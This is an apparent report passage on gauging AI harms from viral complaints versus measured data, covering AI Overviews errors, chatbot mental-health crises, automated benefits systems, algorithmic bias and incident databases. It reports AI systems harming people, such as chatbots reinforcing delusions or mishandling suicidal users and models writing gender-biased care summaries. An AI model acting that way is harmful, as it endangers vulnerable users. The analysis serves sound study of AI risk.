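In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, to everyone in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of Overviews that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In its reply, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the glue advice to a discussion forum. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Google also said that many screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

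Google wrote that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an Overview. This rate covers content that was harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it would not include an Overview that gave the wrong year for a battle. If a question that a million people ask counts as one unique query, the rate also doesn't show how many people saw each answer. Google gave no number for accuracy, saying only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, its older boxes of text from web pages.

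Oumi, an outside start-up, has since measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews directly. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*) reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October and again in February, using a set of factual questions that OpenAI had compiled. Google objected that some of the answers in the set were wrong and that the questions were unlike real searches. The second objection matters more, because OpenAI chose questions that language models found difficult.

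In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) instead used 55,393 real trending searches, taken over 40 days. They split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and used software to check each claim against the pages the Overview cited.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | Unique queries with an Overview that broke content rules | Fewer than 1 in 7 million |
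| The Star, October 2025 | Wrong answers to difficult factual questions | 15% |
| The Star, February 2026 | Wrong answers to difficult factual questions | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Claims that a cited page contradicted | 2.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Claims that no cited page mentioned | 7.0% |

The last row is the weakest evidence of error, because a claim can be true without appearing on the cited pages. Xu and colleagues also could not read the social media and video pages that some Overviews cited. They found that 11.0% of claims lacked proper support, including those on which cited pages disagreed, but estimated that the missing pages could lower this to about 5.3%. The software also wrongly flagged some weather claims, because the forecast had often changed by the time it checked. Even so, with an average of 13 claims per Overview, there was roughly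 one contradicted claim for every three Overviews.

The Star reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate seems to assume that every search produces an Overview, since five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those wrong. Xu and colleagues got an Overview for only 13.7% of their queries. At that rate, the total would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour, and fewer if people usually ask easier questions than Oumi did. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also pointed out that the test did not examine whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

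The 2024 outcry was therefore right that Overviews made mistakes, but it focused on the wrong ones. Anyone can see that eating rocks is bad advice, which made the answer fun to share and unlikely to fool many people. One of Oumi's examples was an Overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it had opened in 1986. Hardly anyone would notice that error, and it would not go viral. An equally plausible mistake about a medicine would be just as hard to notice and could do much more damage. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 95%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining 5% contains errors of the kind that readers are least able to catch.

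### Chatbots and mental health crises

The public first heard of chatbots worsening delusions or suicidal thoughts mostly through individual stories and lawsuits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

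ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The best-known name for the problem, "AI psychosis", refers to the rarest of OpenAI's three categories.

The estimates are also fragile. OpenAI warned that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis. If OpenAI's software finds 18 of them and wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others, it will flag 68 people, or close to 0.07%, and about three-quarters of them will be false alarms. The real number could also be higher than the estimate, because people in a crisis don't always mention it to a chatbot.

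None of this shows that ChatGPT caused a crisis. Some of these people were ill before they used it, and some probably turned to it for help. In a 2023 government survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such users even if it had no effect on them. The 0.15% figure is consistent with ChatGPT helping most of the 1.2 million people, and also with it making things worse for one in a hundred of them, which would be 12,000 people in a week.

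OpenAI's tests of the model's replies give better evidence of the hazard. In automated grading of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the 27% does not represent everyday use, and the company wrote both the test and the standard for passing it. Still, the result suggests that the August version had a real fault while the public was arguing about whether the individual stories were typical.

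Hospital records offer evidence from outside the company. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions involving AI. The researchers searched the records of the centre's 215,712 mental health patients for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found 73 patients with psychosis. After reading the notes, they judged that 28 of these had AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used one without apparent harm. Counting all 73 as AI psychosis would have more than doubled the total.

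Twenty-eight cases among 215,712 patients is about one in 7,700. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reported that 61% of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis. This may be because chatbots are more dangerous for people who have not yet learned to recognise their symptoms. It may also be because clinicians question new patients more thoroughly about what they were doing before they fell ill.

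A Danish study produced a higher figure. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, or about one in 1,400. This figure isn't directly comparable with Vanderbilt's because it includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. Both studies probably undercount, since they rely on clinicians having noted a patient's chatbot use, and they miss anyone who never sought treatment.

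Records like these can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. A rise in diagnoses since ChatGPT's release would not establish this either. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12 million people in Ontario, in which new cases among 14- to 20-year-olds rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

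It is therefore too early to say whether the public worries too much or too little about chatbots and mental health. A typical user almost certainly does not run a high risk of psychosis, but the 0.07% figure is not a reason to stop worrying, because the harm can be fatal and the number of users is very large.

### A bottle of water per prompt

People can drop an estimate's conditions when they repeat it, as happened with AI's water use. Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues calculated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on where and when it ran. In many posts, this became a bottle for every question. The *Washington Post*, working with Ren's group, later provided a source for the larger figure when it estimated in 2024 that writing a 100-word email with the more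 powerful GPT-4 took 519 millilitres.

Companies published much lower figures in 2025. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.26 millilitres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.32. At Google's rate, a bottle would be enough for about 1,900 prompts. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used by the power stations that supply them, an omission Ren objected to. The French company Mistral, which counted more of the supply chain, reported 45 millilitres for an answer about a page long. These figures differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on what they include, but all are less than a tenth of a bottle.

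OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's rate, that would take 800,000 litres of water a day, about a third of an Olympic swimming pool, spread over many sites. The viral claim was therefore a bad guide to how much water one person's chatbot use takes. It was also the wrong statistic for a town deciding whether to allow a data centre, because the town needs to know how much water that site will take from the local supply in a dry summer.

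### Why some harms stay quiet

People who complained about AI advice to put glue on pizza could show others the advice. When an automated system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the letter looks like any other refusal, and someone whom a system leaves off a list for extra medical care gets no letter. Neither person can see how the system treated others, so each may blame bad luck or their own mistake. The same fault can therefore affect a thousand people without any of them suspecting a pattern.

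Harms that build slowly also get too little attention. A debt that grows over three years, or an illness that worsens because a nurse never called, has no single day on which it becomes news. By the time the harm is clear, it may be hard to prove that the software had anything to do with it.

The people who could see a pattern often have reasons to keep it private. Companies treat their models as trade secrets, and agencies say that explaining a fraud detection system would help fraudsters evade it. The people affected tend to be poor, ill or short of time, and they may fear angering the agency that pays their rent. Most people also do not want to post under their own name about being accused of fraud.

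### Three benefits systems

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. It checked claims for discrepancies and could generate fraud accusations without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks, so someone who earned everything in January and claimed benefits in March could seem to have hidden wages. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it treated failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute.

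A state review in 2017 examined 62,784 fraud findings from MiDAS's first two years. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff were involved in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Most articles quote an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review limited to 22,427 automated cases. Lawyers and a trade union sued in April 2015, but the scale of the problem became widely known only around the start of 2017, more than three years after the launch.

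Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with even simpler arithmetic. From 2016 it divided benefit recipients' annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Their annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would demand money back unless they could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

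The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. Some of them did owe something, so a single error rate would be misleading, but averaging gave the government no legal basis for any of these debts. Unlike a typical hidden harm, Robodebt got public attention early. Victims were telling their stories in newspapers and under #NotMyDebt by January 2017, within months of the automated letters. That attention did not change the policy for almost three years, until November 2019, when the government was about to lose a court case. A royal commission later found that the responsible minister had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

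In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority accused parents of fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and made them repay years of benefits. Some owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. The authority had recovered money in this all-or-nothing way since 2005. In 2013 it added a machine-learning model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International called the result discriminatory in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

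The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but most of the country learned of the affair from journalists and two persistent members of parliament in 2018 and 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Nobody has published an error rate for the model, and it can't be blamed for every case, because much of the damage came from a harsh rule and from investigators who suspected all the clients of certain childcare agencies.

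| System | Technology | People affected | Known error rate | Time until wide attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | About 44,000 false findings | 85% when fully automated, 44% with staff involved | About three years |
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaging of annual income | About 433,000 | None, but no debt based on averaging alone was lawful | Months |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Strict recovery rules, with a machine-learning risk model from 2013 | More than 40,000 parents | None | More than a decade after 2005, about five years after the model |

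Fixed rules and division by 26 were enough to cause harm on this scale without machine learning, because the agencies applied them to huge numbers of people and left those people to prove their innocence. People worried about AI can therefore overlook a dangerous system because it doesn't seem intelligent.

### Faults that no victim could have reported

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital algorithm and found a harm that produced almost no complaints. American hospitals and insurers use such algorithms on about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates, to select patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) compared one widely used algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

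The algorithm was trained on past data to predict the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But the health system had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 18% to 47%.

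The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the bias. Patients didn't know they had a score, and even a patient who did would have needed thousands of other people's records to discover the bias. Researchers found it because they had access to both the scores and the records, and the manufacturer then worked with them to reduce it.

Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics looked for a similar fault in large language models. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took the real case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care in England, made copies that changed only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both versions. In 29,616 pairs of summaries, Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. It described one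 man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same notes as independent. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

Many English councils already use AI to summarise case notes. A social worker who reads in a summary that a woman is managing well may offer her less help. Rickman did not know which models the councils used and did not measure anyone's care, so this is evidence of a hazard but not of how likely it is to cause harm. But a woman who got fewer hours of help would have had no reason to suspect the software, because she would never have seen what it might have written about a man with the same needs.

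### What predicts each mistake

People are likely to give a harm too much weight when the output is obviously wrong and when a single example seems to show the whole problem. The rocks and glue examples had both features. The bottle of water was a concrete image that spread without the conditions attached to the original estimate. People who shared these claims had no totals to compare them with, and the companies that had totals published them late or answered a different question.

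People are likely to give a harm too little weight when its victims can't make the comparison needed to recognise it. This applies to the hospital patients and to anyone who reads a plausible but false Overview. A harm is also easier to miss if the victims blame themselves or if the institution responsible holds the only records. The sophistication of the technology seems to make little difference. Robodebt is a reason not to rely too much on these features, because its victims were visible almost from the start.

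Someone eventually discovered all of these harms, so the cases can't show how many similar harms remain hidden or what those have in common. They probably also make hidden harms look easier to discover than they are. Michigan sent questionnaires to the people it accused, which lawyers could then collect and compare. Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital that was willing to share its records. If an algorithm affects people without notifying them, and its owner doesn't let outsiders see the data, nobody may ever be able to complain about the harm or measure it.

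## How much a viral report should change an estimate of risk

Companies and regulators usually have to react to a viral complaint before anyone has measured the harm, but they can still estimate it roughly. The complaint's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the fault were widespread than if it were a fluke. People who monitor medicines and cars have worked with public reports for decades, so their records offer a way to check this reasoning.

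### From a complaint to a probability

In this invented example, a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot recommending a dangerous mix of medicines, and the post goes viral. The fault may be systemic, meaning that something in the chatbot's design or training makes it give such answers to many people, or it may be a fluke that hardly anyone else will see. The company's engineers think, from experience, that one in ten faults like this is systemic. They also think a systemic fault is three times as likely as a fluke to set off a viral complaint.

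Of 1,000 such faults, 100 would be systemic and 900 would be flukes. If 30% of the systemic faults and 10% of the flukes go viral, the company will face 30 viral complaints about systemic faults and 90 about flukes. A viral complaint therefore has a 30 in 120 chance of being about a systemic fault, which raises the engineers' estimate from 10% to 25%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer with less counting. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds of a systemic fault were 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

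The engineers then ask the chatbot the same question in several hundred wordings. Suppose this test would give a bad result for 80% of systemic faults but only 4% of flukes. A bad result is then 20 times as likely under a systemic fault as under a fluke, so it raises the odds of a systemic fault from 3:9 to 60:9, or about 87%. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a systemic fault falls to about 6.5%, which is lower than before anyone complained.

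A follow-up test changes the estimate of risk much more than the outcry does, because one-off failures often go viral but seldom recur in a good test. The test needs new prompts, though, because engineers who only retype the prompt in the screenshot will learn little beyond how the system responds to that prompt.

Nobody has measured the factor of three for complaints about AI. It should be close to 1 for an odd answer that spread because it supported one side of an old dispute, and well above 3 for a full conversation that other people have independently reproduced. The starting estimate matters just as much. If only one fault in 100 were systemic, the same complaint would raise the chance of a systemic fault to 3%, and the same test result would raise it to 38%.

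### Why reposts add almost nothing

Multiplying the odds by three for every post would be a mistake. Ten posts would then bring the chance of a systemic fault to 99.98%, even if they all contained the same screenshot.

People would be about as likely to repost a fluke as a real problem, so each repost has a likelihood ratio of about 1. After a thousand reposts, the estimate should still be 25%, and the engineers should count the report and its reposts as one observation.

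Separate first-hand reports can each raise the estimate. If three users independently reported the fault, and each report tripled the odds, the chance would rise from 10% to 75%. The second and third reports should raise it less if those users went looking for the fault after seeing the first post, since a large enough crowd will find even a rare fault.

### Fifty cases could mean 500 or 500,000

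Suppose the company confirms 50 cases, each from a different user. To estimate how many people the fault affected, it has to divide 50 by the reporting rate, the share of affected people who post about it or report it.

Fifty posted cases of a failure imply 500 affected users if one in ten affected users posts about it, but 500,000 if only one in 10,000 does. For a product with ten million users, those totals are one user in 20,000 and one in 20. Examining the 50 cases more closely would not reveal which estimate is right.

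The reporting rate can also change from week to week. Ten times as many posts could mean ten times as many failures, or the same number of failures and ten times as many people who have heard that they should post.

### When a 25% chance is enough to act

A company can be right to act on a fault that is probably not systemic. Suppose that pausing a feature costs $1 million, and that a systemic fault would do $10 million of harm, all of which the pause would avert. If there is a 25% chance that the fault is systemic, pausing averts $2.5 million of harm on average, which is more than it costs. The pause is therefore worthwhile, even though three out of four such pauses would be over a fluke.

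The break-even probability is the loss from the pause divided by the harm it would prevent, which is 10% here. The engineers' estimate was already 10% before the complaint, so even weak evidence was enough to change the decision.

Whether to pause the feature depends on how severe the harm would be. If the harm were 3 units, a pause would prevent only 0.75 units of expected harm, and the company should keep the feature running while it investigates. If the harm were 1,000 units, a pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. Almost every complaint about a potentially fatal fault would justify a pause, which is a good reason to have less disruptive responses ready, such as blocking one kind of question.

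A pause does less good when the harm can be repaired afterwards. A company can refund a wrong charge but cannot undo a death. If it could repair 8 of the 10 units of harm, the pause would save only 0.5 units on average. Responses also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Switching a feature off for two days is much easier to reverse than deleting a model that people have built their work around.

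The company could also test first and pause only if the result is bad. Say the test takes a day, and a tenth of the harm would occur during that day.

- The harm during the day of waiting costs 0.25 units on average (25% of 1).
- The test has a 23% chance of giving a bad result and prompting a pause, which adds 0.23.
- There is a 5% chance that the fault is systemic and the test misses it, which adds 0.45 (5% of the remaining 9).

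The total loss from waiting is 0.93 units, slightly less than the 1 unit lost by pausing immediately. If half of the harm would occur on the first day, waiting would lead to a loss of 1.25 units on that day alone, and the company should pause at once.

### What drug regulators do without a rate

Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. They often lack a reliable figure for how many people took a drug, so they can't turn the reports into a rate. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The numbers in this table are invented.

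| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 4% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. Drug X meets a common rule for flagging drugs for further study, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test that suggests the gap is unlikely to be chance.

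Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that such a ratio does not measure risk. Two changes to the table show why. If news coverage tripled the reports of liver injury to 120, the ratio would jump to 11, even though the drug had injured no more people. If Drug X instead became safer by causing half as many other problems, the ratio would rise to 7.7, making the drug look worse.

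Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the method as a first screening, after which clinicians need to read the individual reports. They also warn about duplicates. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found 61,780 cases in the US database with more than one entry for the same drugs, reactions, date, age and gender. That was almost 1% of the reports, but three copies of a single report would be enough to meet the three-report minimum.

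Comparisons with proper studies of risk give mixed results. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* discusses a more encouraging comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, but the researchers had picked pairs whose evidence was already strong enough to make European regulators act.

Notoriety bias is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more harm. It can spread to similar products. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause severe muscle breakdown, people reported the same problem more often for other drugs in its class. Cutroneo and colleagues add that, according to the latest studies, this bias matters less for detecting new side effects than previously thought.

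*Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) examined reports on 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a public list for closer monitoring. It compared the 12 months before and after listing and found no immediate jump in reports for any of the medicines, but some gradual increase. An official list attracts much less attention than a scandal, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a week of headlines.

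Regulators never hear about most drug side effects. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of underreporting was 94%, so doctors and patients reported only about one reaction in 17. People don't reliably report the worst reactions either. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. An Australian centre did better, reporting 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

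Fifty reports would imply 1,250 cases at the Canadian rate and 70 at the Australian one. Researchers could calculate these rates only because hospital records gave them a second, more complete count. Most harms from chatbots have no such count, so knowing the underreporting rate would be useful even if it were as high as 94%.

### Toyota's runaway cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepts complaints about cars from anyone. For years, some Toyota drivers had reported unintended acceleration. In August 2009, a Lexus, a Toyota brand, crashed near San Diego with its accelerator pedal trapped by a floor mat, killing four people. Toyota announced a large recall that October and another in January 2010, and Congress held hearings.

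NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) shows how the publicity affected complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas, 71% of which came after the October recall. NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal incidents in the ten years before the recall and 39 in the five months after it, about 80 times the earlier rate. But half of the newly reported incidents were more than two years old, and some dated back to 2001.

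Incident dates let investigators separate new failures from old ones that people had only just reported. Over the decade, people filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed only 42% of unintended acceleration complaints that quickly, and 26% were about incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other carmakers and unrelated faults also rose. An AI company can make the same check if it asks people when a failure happened, since a post's date shows only when they reported it.

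NHTSA asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) suggests three reasons publicity brings in reports: drivers learn that they can complain, they reconsider an incident they had dismissed as trivial, or they hope for money. It also suggests that drivers who regain control are less likely to report what happened. Complaints would then overstate how often these incidents end badly.

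Many people blamed the electronic throttle, which had replaced the mechanical link between the pedal and the engine. NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of software, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and took apart components from cars whose owners had complained. They found two ways the electronics could theoretically open the throttle wide, but no evidence that either had happened on the road. NASA cautioned that this lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". In the chatbot example, too, a clean test result lowered the chance of a systemic fault but still left it at 6.5%.

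NHTSA identified two mechanical defects, pedals that floor mats could trap and pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because of them. For most of the other complaints, the agency thought drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* reviews NHTSA's study of 58 crashes that might have involved unintended acceleration. Investigators excluded 18 because the crash recorder data were missing or unusable, or the crash did not fit that description. They attributed one of the other 40 to a trapped pedal and 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed that the driver had never touched the brake. The drivers who insisted that their brakes had failed were probably sincere, which is a reason to check even a detailed and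 honest account against a log.

Just five complaints led investigators to the floor-mat defect in 2007, two years before the uproar. Most complaints described a sudden lurch at low speed, often in a car park, but these five drivers reported long acceleration at high speed and a pedal that would not come back up. Investigators inspected the cars and found loose rubber mats that could trap the pedal.

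They then sent a survey to more than 1,800 owners of one Lexus model. About 600 replied, and 35 of them said a mat had interfered with the pedal. That is 6% of those who replied, or about 2% of everyone surveyed if no one who failed to reply had the problem. Either figure was far more useful than a complaint count, because the survey went to a known number of owners. Toyota recalled the mats, but the fatal crash in 2009 involved the same model with a mat meant for a different car.

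The number of complaints per car is not always enough to estimate risk. In the 1980s the Audi 5000 drew 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 for all cars. A television programme had portrayed the car as out of control, which encouraged more owners to complain. Investigators blamed drivers for pressing the wrong pedal, but thought the unusual pedal and seat layout might have made that mistake more likely. The high complaint rate therefore reflected some mixture of publicity and a real design problem, and the rate alone could not show how much each contributed.

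### Two rushes of complaints about tyres

Publicity can also bring in reports of a serious defect. In 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, reported on crashes involving Firestone tyres. McGraw Hill's *tire recall* describes how complaints then reached NHTSA almost all at once, mostly from Texas. Firestone's parent company had been looking into allegations about the tyres since at least 1992, but a sceptic who saw only this cluster of complaints could easily have dismissed it as a local panic.

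NHTSA opened an investigation into Firestone tyres in May 2000, based on 90 reports that included four deaths. In August, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres because their treads could come off. By January 2001, the agency had about 4,300 complaints alleging 148 deaths (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001, *Firestone Tire Recall*). The tyres can't have become that much more dangerous in eight months, so much of the increase probably came from people reporting older accidents.

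NHTSA then examined similar Firestone tyres that the company had not recalled. These had fewer recorded failures, but they were also newer, and treads generally came off only after several years. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) found that tyres from two of the plants were failing in much the same pattern as recalled tyres had at the same age. Investigators also scanned randomly collected tyres from southern states and found far worse internal cracks than in competitors' tyres. They concluded that the unrecalled tyres made before May 1998 and fitted to sport utility vehicles were also defective. The low failure count had understated the danger because the tyres had not yet had time to fail.

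Another rush of complaints concerned Firestone's Steeltex tyres. According to a company statement carried by Just Auto, all but two of the complaints behind a new NHTSA inquiry arrived after the August 2000 recall of other Firestone tyres. Two law firms later petitioned the agency to investigate Steeltex again, but it concluded in its *Denial of Tire Defect Petition* that further spending on the investigation did not appear warranted. The denial doesn't prove that the Steeltex tyres were safe. But both rushes of complaints followed publicity about Firestone, so their timing did not help determine which tyres were defective. Evidence of failures at a given age and of cracks in the rubber settled the question for the recalled tyres and those most like them.

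### What AI incident databases count

No public complaint system like NHTSA's covers most AI products, and laws requiring companies to report incidents are still narrow. Researchers therefore use databases built mainly from news stories. Volunteers submit articles about harm from AI to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them into incidents. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD runs a similar monitor.

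A harm enters such a database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and tells a journalist, the journalist publishes a story, and a volunteer or a search program finds that story. If half of the harms that reached each of these five steps passed it, the database would contain about 3% of all harms. If a tenth did, it would contain one in 100,000. These percentages are invented, but they show how a fivefold difference at each step can make one kind of harm about 3,000 times more likely to be recorded than another.

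Studies of the databases have found skews of this sort. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another database, and China for 5.9%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. These companies also have more users, so some of the skew may reflect real harm.

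How much a viral report should change the estimate also depends on the kind of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that the sources favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms such as a growing dependence on a chatbot. None included a child's own account, because all came through journalists, lawyers, regulators or platforms.

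Even the number of articles about an incident is a poor measure of public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single volunteer often submits many of them. One such volunteer stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. Similarly, one independent research site supplied the largest share of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, so the count could rise if that site hired more researchers, even if the agents stayed the same.

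### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of recorded incidents equals exposure times the harm rate times the reporting rate. Reports could therefore rise sixfold even if the harm rate per conversation halved.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
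| Reports | 10 | 60 |

A newspaper could say that reports had risen sixfold, and the company could say that its product was safer. Both would be right, but readers would not learn from either statement that the number of people harmed had risen by half.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these factors for chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who seek support. They found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

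They then estimated the true scale from user numbers and OpenAI's published figures. Conversations in which users sought such support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%.

The totals are probably much too high, because the estimated share of bad responses comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave worse. In their simulation, exposure grew without a rise in the harm rate in 59% of runs, the harm rate rose in 10%, and the trend was too uncertain to classify in 32%. These results are only modest evidence of an improvement, but they show that a tenfold rise in database entries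 doesn't necessarily mean chatbots have become more dangerous.

A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. Reports could then decline for years while the harm kept growing. The paper suggests that underreporting is by far a larger problem than inflation.

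*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a statistical correction that uses Google search data to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from public attention. This should help when a film or a lawsuit causes the attention. But people also search more for a problem that is really getting worse, and the correction might then remove part of the increase it was meant to detect.

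Better data would have to come from inside the companies that use these systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using their private audit records and logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they did any damage. Aviation has long collected such reports in confidence. Near misses rarely make the news, so publicity would affect the logs less, provided that staff recorded them as carefully in quiet months as they did right after a scandal.

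## How AI companies respond to public complaints

A company can check its own records to see whether a viral complaint describes one bad conversation or a widespread problem. Getting from the complaint to a repair takes about eight steps: preserving the evidence, reproducing the failure, finding out how often it happens, judging how serious it is, limiting the harm, finding the cause, adding a test and publishing the result. The order can vary, and it often makes sense to limit the harm before finding the cause. The most useful accounts of these steps come from post-incident reports, in which companies explain what they got wrong.

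### Preserving the evidence and reproducing the failure

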